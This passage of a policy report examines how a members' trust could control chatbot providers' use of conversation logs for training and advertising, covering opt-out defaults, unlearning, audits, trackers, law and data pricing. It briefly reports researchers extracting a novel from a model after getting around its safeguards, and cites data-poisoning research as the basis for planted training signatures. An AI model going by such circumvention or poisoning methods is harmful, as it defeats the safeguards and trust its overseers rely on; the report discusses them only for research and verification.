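Christakis concludes that every major provider now trains on consumers' conversations by default, although DeepSeek, a Chinese service, publishes too little to show exactly how its default works. Jennifer King and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about six American developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which covers 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Their evidence about Amazon is weaker because the company's written policies do not mention training on chats, and the researchers relied on a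 notice inside its chatbot.

These defaults have changed little since. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reported in late September that most major chatbots still trained on consumers' conversations by default. The same week, James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026) listed Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok among the services that collect conversations to improve their responses. The table combines Christakis's findings with the rules in Google's notice, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

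| Service | Trains unless the user acts | How a user refuses | What a refusal does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | A setting, or a request through the privacy portal | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turning "Keep activity" off, which also stops Gemini saving chats to the user's history | Sending feedback releases the last 24 hours of chats |
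| Claude | Yes | A setting | Runs already under way, and safety uses of chats that automatic filters flag |
| Grok | Yes | A setting on the social network X, and separate ones on grok.com | Rating an answer can release the conversation |
| DeepSeek | Its policy allows training, but the default is unclear | Its policy mentions an opt-out without clear steps | Unclear |

The feedback rule could undo a trustee's work without the member noticing. If the pregnant woman clicks thumbs-down on a poor answer about her blood test, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even though she has opted out. Christakis recommends that providers stop letting a click override an account-wide choice, or at least warn the user clearly first. A trust should ask for the same in any contract.

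Providers also differ on how an opt-out affects older conversations. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after an opt-out, which leaves a member's earlier chats unprotected unless the trustee also has them erased. Anthropic stops using both new and stored chats in future training runs.

Google users who want to return to last week's conversation have to leave "Keep activity" on, which also means accepting training. In Europe, a trustee could avoid this trade-off by objecting to the use of typed chats, for which Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and by withdrawing members' consent for the use of voice recordings and live video.

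Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats until autumn 2025. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) presented the change as a choice that existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. Christakis counts it as training by default, because users who accepted the new terms without switching the setting off counted as agreeing. That description better fits what a hurried user would experience. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years with training on and 30 days with it off. Deleting a chat overrides the longer period. Otherwise, five years is long enough for one conversation to be used to train several generations of models.

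OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business users in this way. Providers can therefore already separate one group's logs from everyone else's for an organisation with a contract. A trust could buy business accounts for its members, though somebody would have to pay for them and members would have to switch to them.

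Opt-in training for consumers is workable too. King and colleagues report that Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Opt-in training might also be closer to what adults want. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted use for training.

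### Why a late refusal achieves less

If the woman deletes her conversation, models already trained on it do not change, and other copies of it may remain. When Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model to remove particular personal information is not currently feasible. Instead, the company uses a blocklist to keep the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers, and it filters them out of future training runs. It does this only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. Someone with a common name may fail that test, and a conversation with the name removed would probably fail it too. A blocklist is a reasonable remedy for a person whom ChatGPT describes falsely, but it does little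 for a trust member who objects that a company trained a model on her conversations about her pregnancy.

A model trained on a member's conversations may repeat their words, because models can reproduce passages from their training data, which researchers call memorisation. Christakis describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, published in early 2026, that tested how much of well-known books leading models could reproduce. The researchers often gave a model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then prompted it repeatedly for more. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers also extracted nearly all of one novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards.

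Books are close to the worst case for memorisation, because famous novels appear in many copies and quotations online and anyone can look up the opening line to use as a prompt. A private conversation usually appears once, and a stranger does not know how it begins. Google's own tests of its Gemini 2 models, which Christakis also cites, found no personal information among the passages classed as memorised, though the tests could have missed some. The danger to most members is therefore small. It is greater for someone whose former partner has seen part of the conversation and could use it as a prompt.

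Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The reliable method is to retrain from scratch without that data, which for a large model takes about as much computation as the original run. Developers can reduce the computation by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. They then need to retrain only the model whose part contained the withdrawn record, but the combined system usually performs worse.

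Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model so that it gives poor or neutral answers on the material it should forget. These may only hide the information, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further training. The surest test is to compare the adjusted model with one trained without the data, but unlearning is meant to avoid having to train that second model. Unlearning might eventually suppress one memorised passage well enough for a worried member, but it would help much less if 100,000 people wanted to withdraw the diffuse influence of all their conversations, even if that influence is small.

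Providers replace their models regularly, so a trust would do better to ask them to exclude its members' logs from the next model and set a date for retiring the old one. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 for about twenty months, from November 2022 until OpenAI retired the model in July 2024. A contract could also require early retirement of any model trained in breach of the members' instructions. Regulators have imposed similar penalties. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A provider would resist such a clause for its main chatbot, but might accept it for a smaller model, such as a filter that detects users in danger.

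### How an outsider could check

A trustee who has refused training needs evidence that the provider complied. The most direct evidence would be a list of the identifiers of all the conversations used in each training run. The provider could publish a digital fingerprint of the list before training started, so that nobody could alter the list later without detection. An auditor could then compare the list with the identifiers in members' exported copies. The provider would have to record the identifiers before it separated conversations from accounts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary cannot show whether one member's conversation was included.

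An auditor with access to the company could go further by reading staff access logs and tracing a sample of refused conversations through the provider's systems. The weakness, as UK Biobank discovered, is that most of the evidence comes from the institution under inspection, so a provider that kept a second, undisclosed dataset could pass the audit.

Membership tests estimate whether a particular text was in the training data without relying on the provider's records. They measure how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they didn't. A trust could supply the texts from exported copies of members' conversations, but the provider would have to let the tester see the model's word probabilities. The test would have to use the members' messages, because the chatbot's replies would be nearly useless as evidence. A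 model usually predicts its own writing well whether or not it was trained on it.

Suppose such a test wrongly flags 1% of members whose logs the provider never used. Among 100,000 members who refused, it would flag about 1,000 even if the provider had obeyed, and chance would normally move that figure by only thirty or so. If the provider secretly used the logs of 1,000 members and the test caught half of them, the total would rise to about 1,490. The trust would then have strong evidence of a breach, though two thirds of the flagged members would be false alarms. If the test caught only 2% of them, the total would be about 1,010, which is within normal variation. The lower catch rate is more realistic because a conversation that a model processed only once is hard to detect.

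Confidential computing restricts in advance what the provider can do with the logs. A program runs inside a protected part of a processor, where the machine's owner cannot read the data, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program. A provider could agree to unlock members' logs only for a program that drops refused conversations. Christakis proposes a related channel called Sealed Mode for sensitive subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, little human access and cryptographic limits on the provider. But the chip's statement covers only the program it names, so it gives no evidence about any other copy of the logs elsewhere in the company.

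For some purposes, the provider does not need to train on the logs. To find out how often its chatbot handles pregnancy questions badly, for example, it could have software sort the conversations and release only totals, with a minimum group size so that no total describes just one or two people. Totals work for research and measuring safety, but they cannot replace the example conversations used in fine-tuning.

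If the provider needs to train, it can use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. This reduces memorisation but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions about groups.

### A public trust that licenses training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a much more powerful body than a members' trust. A national public trust, in a country with many AI developers such as the United States or Britain, would collect training data from the web and from paid annotators and license it to companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would use the money to support artists and others whose work the models draw on, and it could require audits as a condition of the licence. Some data, such as the records that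 large technology companies hold on their users, cannot be collected from the web. The trust could encourage people to transfer their data, or the government could require the transfer.

The trust's power depends on developers using only its data, so the trust must be able to verify that they do. Chan and colleagues divide this verification into three checks.

The trust would plant secret signatures in its data so that it could confirm whether a developer had trained on it. Each signature pairs an unusual prompt with a secret answer, and a model trained on the data should give that answer when the trust enters the prompt. The idea comes from research on sabotaging models, in which altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model produce a chosen caption for a particular picture. The signatures must be hard to find, work after a single pass through the data, and not harm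 the model. Chan and colleagues do not know whether any method can satisfy all their requirements.

To confirm that the developer used nothing else, the trust would ask for snapshots of the model taken during training and a record of the data used between them. It would then repeat selected stretches of the training and check whether the results nearly matched the snapshots. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original run. Checking only the stretches where the model changed most would take less, but there is no proof that this would catch a developer who cheated carefully. Developers would also have to reveal their models to the checkers.

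Verifying a model does not help if the company then offers the public a different one. A cloud company that hosts the model could compare its fingerprint with the verified version's and refuse to run anything else. If the developer uses its own computers, the trust could ask the verified and public models the same unusual questions and compare the responses. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little if nobody outside the developer has a copy of the verified model.

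A chat-log trust has almost the opposite task, because it has to show that its members' conversations were left out of training. It could borrow the signature method. Members who had refused training could type secret phrases into their chats, and the trust could later test whether the model completes them. But if the provider selects one conversation in a thousand at random for fine-tuning, and a thousand members each plant one phrase, there is a 37% chance that the provider selects none of them. The trust would need about 3,000 phrases for a 95% chance that the provider selects at least one. Even then, the provider's filters might remove the phrase, and a model trained on it only once might not memorize it. A completed phrase would be strong evidence of a breach, but a failure to complete any would be very weak evidence that the provider had complied.

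Repeating parts of the training run would be more conclusive, but whoever did it would see the provider's model and many other users' conversations. A regulator, or an auditor legally bound to secrecy, would therefore be a more plausible choice than a membership body. Compulsory transfer of chat logs also looks much worse than compulsory transfer of web pages, because it would put a whole country's private conversations in one public institution, with the risks of theft and political pressure.

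### What the Canadian regulators obtained

Unlike a trust, regulators can demand answers from a provider. In the Canadian investigation, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta used extensive written statements from OpenAI, interviews with its employees and their own tests of the models. Even so, much of what they learned about training came from OpenAI's own account.

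The Canadian privacy regulators accepted that using conversations to improve ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, and that the benefits were proportionate to the privacy risk that remained after OpenAI filtered the data. OpenAI argued that users had consented implicitly, but the federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators found that it needed express consent, because its filters could not reliably keep sensitive information out and many users did not expect anyone to train on or read their conversations. Quebec's regulator found that the setting that allowed training on conversations should have been off by default.

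OpenAI gives people information from its training datasets only when it can verify that the information relates uniquely to them. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears in the datasets. A trustee who asked which of her members' logs had been used to train a model would therefore probably get no useful answer.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several commitments:

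- Within three months, to tell people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may review their chats and train on them, before they type their first message.
- Within six months, to make exported data easier to read, and to report on the controls that keep retired datasets out of new training.
- To send the regulators quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met every commitment.

Those reports are the closest existing equivalent to the inspection a trust would want, but OpenAI writes them itself. None of the commitments changes the default or gives users a new way to refuse training.

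The regulators differed on whether this was enough. The federal commissioner treated the case as conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI's models are built on data collected from the web without consent, and that OpenAI could not obtain that consent. Quebec left its findings on consent and retention unresolved and may take further action. No fine appears in the published overview. OpenAI had retired both models under investigation by April 2025, more than a year before the findings came out.

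Quebec's position that training should be opt-in would help a trust more than any of the checking tools. The provider would have to leave out the conversations of any member who had said nothing. The trustee would only need to pass on permissions, and the provider would have to show that it had one for each conversation it used.

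## How a trust's decision would apply to advertising and profiling

A provider chooses advertisements separately for each conversation, so it can comply with a trust's refusal from the next message onwards. Anyone with an account can see which advertisements it chose. A trust therefore has a better chance of controlling the use of logs for advertising than for training.

Suppose the 100,000 members accept advertising in general but vote to ban targeting based on conversations about health or grief. To know what the provider would have to change, the trustee first needs to know where the provider's advertising system gets its information.

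### How a conversation becomes an advertisement

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had extended them to Britain, Brazil, Japan and several other countries, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

An advertiser sets the most it will pay for a view or a click, and can add "context hints" describing conversations where its product might be relevant. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click. If the pregnant woman asks ChatGPT to plan a quiet week by the sea, OpenAI's software compares her conversation with the available ads, their hints and the web pages they link to. It then ranks the ads by relevance and price, and might show her one for a beach hotel.

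Accounts differ on whether the system also uses her earlier conversations. In February, OpenAI said it matched advertisements to the current topic, past chats and past interactions with advertisements. In late August, Pogorelec reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) that the system used only the current topic, rough location and device type until the user opted in to more. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system can use past chats and memory whenever personalisation is on.

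The difference is probably geographic. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and Pogorelec seems to describe the choice people there will get. Elsewhere the setting is on by default, according to *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), published by Intelligibberish, an anonymous website that cites OpenAI's documentation.

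| What ChatGPT's advertising system uses | How a member can stop it |
|---|---|
| The current conversation | A plan without advertisements, the "Ads-Free" option on the Free plan, or a Temporary Chat |
| General location and language | The same |
| Past chats and memory | Switching off that setting, or all personalisation |
| Advertisements she clicked or hid | Switching off personalisation, or deleting her advertising data |
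| Lists that advertisers upload | Probably switching off personalisation, since OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid lists where it is unavailable |

Members can therefore refuse all advertising without paying, but the Ads-Free option gives them fewer messages and may remove tools such as image generation. The trustee would need to get them the same protection without those limits.

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, not the woman's conversations. A click can still reveal something about her, because advertisers may add tracking codes to their links. If a hotel runs one advertisement with hints about tiredness and another with hints about surfing, it can give each a different code. When she clicks, the hotel can guess what she was discussing and, if she books, attach the guess to her name. The guess may be wrong, since hints only guide the matching. To prevent such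 guesses, a trust's contract would have to restrict the hints advertisers may use as well as the data they receive.

### Memory as an advertising profile

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory notes about 65 of them. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the preceding message. Zaman and Hoque found almost exactly the same share in four other countries.

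About 7% of the notes contained special-category data under the GDPR, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. More than half of the participants had at least one such note, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asked. The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the notes, and it agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between the two checkers.

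Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of the notes described something about the person's mind, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. A rule about health would not cover a note like that, but a company selling career coaching would find it very useful. A trustee who wants to stop such profiling should ask the provider to keep all memory out of advertising instead of listing forbidden subjects.

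### Lists that advertisers upload

In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested ChatGPT's ad targeting for the news site 404 Media by buying two advertisements, published in October. Both warned users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. Cox added a hint to target people asking about privacy or current technology, and OpenAI ran both ads.

Cox found that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI matches the list to its users, and the advertiser can then target the people on it. Cox gave the minimum as 25,000 entries, but OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* gives it as 25,000 matched users, which is stricter because entries that match nobody don't count.

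Advertisers can use lists of fewer than 25,000 people only to exclude people. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* reports that in July OpenAI had blocked these lists entirely. OpenAI applies the minimum again after subtracting excluded people, so an advertiser can't single someone out by including 25,001 people and excluding all but one.

These lists limit what the members' rule can achieve. If a shop uploads the addresses of customers who bought maternity clothes, the pregnant woman might see its advertisement while planning her holiday, even though OpenAI used none of her health conversations. A trust that represents her only against OpenAI has no say over information that came from the shop.

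OpenAI could easily adapt the same feature to carry out a trust's decision. The software accepts lists of millions of people, with their addresses hashed (scrambled in a way that still allows matching), and usually processes them in 20 to 30 minutes. If the trustee supplied 100,000 hashed addresses, OpenAI could apply the members' rule the same day. At present only advertisers can upload lists, and an exclusion covers a single campaign, so OpenAI would have to accept the trust's list and apply it to every campaign.

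### Trackers from other companies

Some chatbot websites send information to advertising companies even if they show no advertisements. These websites include trackers, pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that count visits and measure advertising. A tracker commonly reports the title of the page a person is viewing, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shopping site. Chatbot websites treat each conversation as a page and generate its title from the user's words, so the tracker might report "Blood test at ten weeks pregnant".

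Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, 25 for general use and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The researchers opened accounts, accepted cookies, typed set prompts and recorded what the browser sent. They found that 21 sites passed conversation titles to trackers and nine passed the user's exact words. On one site that offers an emotional support companion, those words described anxiety and trouble sleeping.

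Of the 21 sites, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and 15 of them sent both the address and the conversation title or text to the same company. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent both to Meta and ByteDance in a single request. Many sites hashed the address, but this offers little protection because a company that already has someone's address can hash it the same way and compare the results.

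Bekos and colleagues measured what left the browser, so they could not tell whether Google or Meta used the titles to choose advertisements. They also tested only from the eastern United States. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier audit of 20 chatbots, used a single prompt per session, which would miss some of the leaks that Bekos and colleagues caught. On three of the nine sites they examined most closely, the title went out only when the user returned to an old conversation.

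In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested nine leading services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, with health-related prompts in Spain, also in May 2026. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. Some services let anyone with the link open a shared conversation, so a tracker that received the link could read all of it.

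All nine chatbots contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the researchers counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's advertising and analytics systems as third parties even when the chatbot belonged to the same company (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). More important for a trust, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active when the researchers rejected optional cookies, so a trustee who only told members to click "reject" would achieve little. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level.

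Providers can fix these leaks quickly. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study by Bekos and colleagues, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the problem. A trust could repeat their test every month with a few accounts and a technician, and it would not need the provider's cooperation. It could also tell members to use software that blocks trackers in the meantime.

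### Which providers rule advertising out

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and advertisements on its other services, including Facebook and Instagram. Users could opt out only by not talking to Meta AI. Meta said it would not use certain subjects for advertising, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The change did not apply at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

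Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. Intelligibberish quotes the tagline of its February 2026 campaign, "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Perplexity tested advertising in 2024 and 2025 but dropped it in February 2026, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* on chatgptads-info, another anonymous site.

A member who wants no advertising could use one of these services. But the company could introduce ads later, so a trust would want a promise not to advertise in a contract with a notice period. It would need to ask about trackers separately, because Oliveira and colleagues found advertising or tracking services in both Claude and Perplexity.

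### Whether users would notice

OpenAI labels its advertisements, places them outside the answers and says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. If a provider did mix advertising into its answers, users would be poor at spotting it. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies. Each of 179 participants used a version with no advertising, unlabelled advertising or labelled advertising. Participants struggled to detect the advertising and rated the unlabelled version's answers more highly. Once they knew about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

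The result suggests that a trustee can't rely on members' complaints to discover a breach and would need a proper test. However, the chatbot was a research prototype, so the result does not show that ChatGPT's labelled advertisements go unnoticed.

### Testing a refusal from outside

Outsiders already test advertising systems with dummy accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from profiling minors for advertising. To check TikTok's compliance, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used four pairs of automated accounts in December 2025. In each pair, one account posed as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old. Both followed the same interest, such as fitness or gaming, so the researchers could compare the ads each account received.

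A trust could adapt this test to ChatGPT by setting up two groups of accounts and having both discuss a pregnancy over several days. The members' refusal would apply to one group, and the other would leave personalisation on. Both groups would then ask the same shopping questions about unrelated things, such as luggage.

The number of questions needed depends on how often advertisements appear. Search Engine Journal reported that SE Ranking, a search marketing company, collected answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found an advertisement with 25.94% of them. At that rate, 1,000 questions per group would produce about 260 advertisements in each group. If a tenth of the advertisements shown to the ordinary accounts were for baby products, those accounts would see 26 of them. If the provider obeyed the refusal, the other accounts would see only the few that appear by chance. A similar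 number in both groups would be strong evidence of a breach.

Comparing groups is essential because a single odd advertisement proves nothing. In SE Ranking's data, about one in seven ChatGPT advertisements were unrelated to the prompt, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

The test could also fail if no baby brand was advertising that week. A trust could avoid this by buying its own advertisement, as Cox did, with a hint about early pregnancy, and checking which accounts received it. However, OpenAI might reject the advertisement, and a provider that recognised the dummy accounts could treat them better than real ones.

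Real members could send the trustee records from their own accounts. ChatGPT's settings show people the advertisements they have viewed and the topics it has used to choose them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes a public collection, ChatGPT Ad Library, a site that sends consumer prompts to ChatGPT and had recorded at least 43,410 advertisements.

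None of these methods can detect a profile that the provider builds but doesn't use for advertising. To find one, the trustee would still depend on access requests and the provider's answers.

### Working one rule through the system

OpenAI already has a rule close to the one the members chose. Under its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, advertisements should not appear in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. The policy also excludes conversations that reveal serious vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness or relationship distress. The woman's message about her partner's drinking should therefore carry no advertisement.

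But OpenAI's rule limits where advertisements appear, while the members' rule limits what the provider uses to choose them. Suppose a member discusses her pregnancy on Monday and asks about holidays on Thursday. OpenAI's policy keeps advertisements out of Monday's conversation, but that conversation could still influence the advertisements she sees on Thursday, because OpenAI's help page lists past chats and memory as signals for choosing advertisements and makes no exception for health. A trustee who accepted OpenAI's policy in place of the members' rule would lose most of what they voted for.

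A contract should contain its own definition of health, because OpenAI can change its policy whenever it likes. In February OpenAI said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, including health. The November policy is narrower, since a passing reference to health does not necessarily exclude a conversation from advertising, and it is unclear whether an ordinary pregnancy is a "sensitive health condition". OpenAI also now lets approved American advertisers promote hospitals, medical tests and health insurance.

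The share of notes that count as health information depends heavily on the definition. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 41% of ChatGPT's notes, while the figures from Dash and colleagues work out at about 4%. Zaman and Hoque included age, gender or occupation given as context for a health question, and habits such as diet and exercise. Without those two categories, their figure falls to about 8.5%. Members voting on the rule should see examples of what each definition would cover.

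The provider's software would have to classify the conversations, since only the provider has them while users are typing. OpenAI concedes that no review system is perfect, but its policy gives no error rate. The model that Zaman and Hoque used to sort health conversations was right in 94% of the 200 cases they checked. Suppose the trust's members start a million conversations a month, and 21% contain health information, as in that study. If the software misclassified 6% of the health conversations and 6% of the rest, it would miss about 13,000 health conversations and block advertising in about 47,000 others each month.

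The first error could mean that a woman who has just had a miscarriage sees advertisements for prams. The second reduces the provider's revenue but does not harm the members. The trustee should therefore insist that the software treat doubtful conversations as protected, even if it then blocks far more than 47,000. A provider would resist, because it would lose more revenue with each doubtful conversation.

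Software already reads every conversation to choose advertisements, so the rule adds no new reader at that stage. But people have to check samples to find out how often the software is wrong, and those samples would include the conversations members wanted to protect. As with the filters used before training, the trust could instead supply invented conversations or real ones from volunteers.

A simpler instruction would avoid much of this. The trustee could require the provider to ignore past chats and memory when choosing advertisements, and to show no advertisements in protected conversations. A classification error would then affect one conversation instead of affecting the member for months. The instruction must also cover ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT uses memory to recommend "a hotel suitable for pregnancy", the current conversation then contains a fact that the rule was meant to keep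 out of ad selection. OpenAI lists personalised replies among the signals it can use to choose advertisements when personalisation is on.

Even then, the provider could guess that she is pregnant from her questions about parental leave, or from patterns in other people's conversations.

### What the law already forbids

Utah's H.B. 452, in force since May 2025, comes closest to the members' rule. It forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots to use what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. Suppliers may still advertise the chatbot itself. They also may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or messages, with narrow exceptions. The state's consumer protection agency can fine them up to $2,500 per violation.

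The law applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe do so. It would probably cover a service sold as an AI therapist but not ChatGPT, although many people use ChatGPT for emotional support. A message about grief could therefore be strongly protected on a small therapy website but unprotected on ChatGPT, where people are most likely to write it.

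| Law | What it restricts | Where it falls short for chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Utah H.B. 452 (2025) | Any use of a person's messages to target advertisements | Covers only mental health chatbots |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Collecting or sharing health data beyond what a service needs without consent, and selling it without signed authorisation | A user can give consent in a hurry |
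| EU Digital Services Act | Advertising on online platforms that relies on profiling with special-category data, or that profiles minors | A private chat may not count as an online platform |
| GDPR right to object | Direct marketing, including the profiling behind it | Each person must object, or mandate someone to |

Newer chatbot laws do not necessarily cover advertising. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. It does not restrict using conversations to choose advertisements.

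Whether the Digital Services Act applies is uncertain for a different reason. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, which fits TikTok much better than a chatbot used for private conversations.

European members have the strongest position. They can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, so a trustee could send identical objections on behalf of 100,000 members. The provider might argue that an advertisement chosen only from the current conversation is not direct marketing to that person. It would find the objection much harder to resist if it chose advertisements using past chats, memory or uploaded lists.

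Outside Europe, the trustee could write Utah's prohibitions into a contract with a general chatbot provider. The prohibitions would apply based on the subject of the conversation instead of the type of chatbot. The provider would have to agree, but the trust could test compliance itself.

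## How much bargaining power pooled conversations give

The trustee needs the provider's agreement for most of the terms a trust would want, and the provider has little reason to agree unless it would lose something by refusing. Supporters of pooling correctly argue that a million people's data is worth a lot even though one person's is worth little. Winn, in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, quotes this argument from Anna Kazlauskas, co-founder of Vana, a network on which people pool copies of their data. But a group can bargain only with what the provider can't get elsewhere, and the provider can get much of the same information from the conversations of people who never joined.

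### Why people sell too cheaply

A company can use one pregnant woman's conversations to make guesses about another. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, worked out how this externality affects the price of data.

Their smallest example has two users, here called Ana and Bea. The company wants to predict a trait of each, such as how much she will spend on baby clothes. Each trait has a variance of 1, and the two traits have a correlation of r. Each woman's log equals her trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1.

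Acemoglu and colleagues measure what the company learns about a person by how far its average squared error falls when it guesses her trait. With no data, the error is 1. The company learns:

- 1/2 about Ana if only Ana shares, because half the variation in her log is noise
- r²/2 about Bea if only Ana shares
- 2/(4 − r²) about each of them if both share

If r is 0.8, Bea's exposure is 0.50 when only she shares her log, 0.32 when only Ana does, and about 0.60 when both do. Suppose Bea wants $100 for each full unit of exposure. If Ana keeps her log private, Bea won't sell for less than $50. But if Ana has sold, selling adds only about 0.28 to Bea's exposure, so she will accept $28. The same is true for Ana, so the company gets both logs for about $55. With a correlation above roughly 0.85, two logs cost the company less than one. At 0.9, it pays about $22 for each, or $44 for both, compared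 with $50 for a single log.

At any price between $28 and $50, each woman's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do. At $30, Bea should accept if she thinks Ana will accept, and refuse if she thinks Ana will refuse. Neither would regret refusing if the other also refused, but neither can be sure the other will. A trustee could solve this by answering for both. The trustee could also hold out for more than $50, because a joint sale exposes each woman by 0.60 and a joint refusal exposes neither. The lowest price worth accepting is therefore about $60 each, more than double what they would get separately.

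A trustee deciding for both women would also turn down some sales that do more harm than good. Without the trustee, at a correlation of 0.8, the company can profit from buying both logs even if the women value their privacy at about twice what the information is worth to the company.

The example makes real markets look better than they are in one respect, because Bea knows exactly what her log reveals, while many chatbot users don't know what happens to theirs. Chatbot companies also don't usually pay cash, but Acemoglu and colleagues count a free service as a form of payment.

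### Why a trust needs nearly everyone

If Bea joins a trust and refuses while Ana sells, the company still learns 0.32 about Bea, and Bea gets nothing for it. That is nearly two thirds of what the company would have learned from her own log.

Weaker correlations can have a similar effect in a larger group. Suppose there are 100 users and the traits of any two have a correlation of 0.3. The table applies the formulas from *Too Much Data* to a trust that decides for all its members whether to sell their data, while everyone outside it sells. The first row shows a person acting alone.

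| Members, out of 100 users | What the company learns about a member if the trust refuses | Lowest price worth accepting per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | $30 |
| 10 | 0.28 | $30 |
| 50 | 0.27 | $31 |
| 90 | 0.19 | $39 |
| 100 | 0 | $58 |

A trust that signs up half the users can justify asking for only about a dollar more than someone negotiating alone. Most of the gain comes from signing up the last ten people, who are likely to be the hardest to recruit.

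Real users resemble some people more than others, though. A trust needs to cover the people whose logs would otherwise reveal information about its members, and they may be a small share of the provider's customers. A trust with 90% of the people who have a rare disease would have more bargaining power than a general trust with a million members, at least over information about that disease.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between companies doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They propose that a third party process people's data before a company receives it, removing whatever the data reveals about others. A trust that held exported copies could in principle do this. But their procedure works on numbers with known correlations, and nobody knows the correlations for free text, such as a conversation about a blood test. A company that wanted the logs to make predictions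 about strangers would also lose most of its reason to pay for them.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, reached a similar result with a different argument. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary only has to pay each person for what her data adds to everyone else's, which shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

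Their formulas show how quickly this happens in a simple case, where everyone has the same taste for a product and each person's idea of it contains as much noise as information. Two consumers together receive 37.5% of what the producer pays, ten receive 1.5%, and a hundred receive 0.015%. A single trust representing all hundred should refuse anything below about 3,400 times the individual price. The producer would still buy the data, because that minimum is only about half of what he would pay for it.

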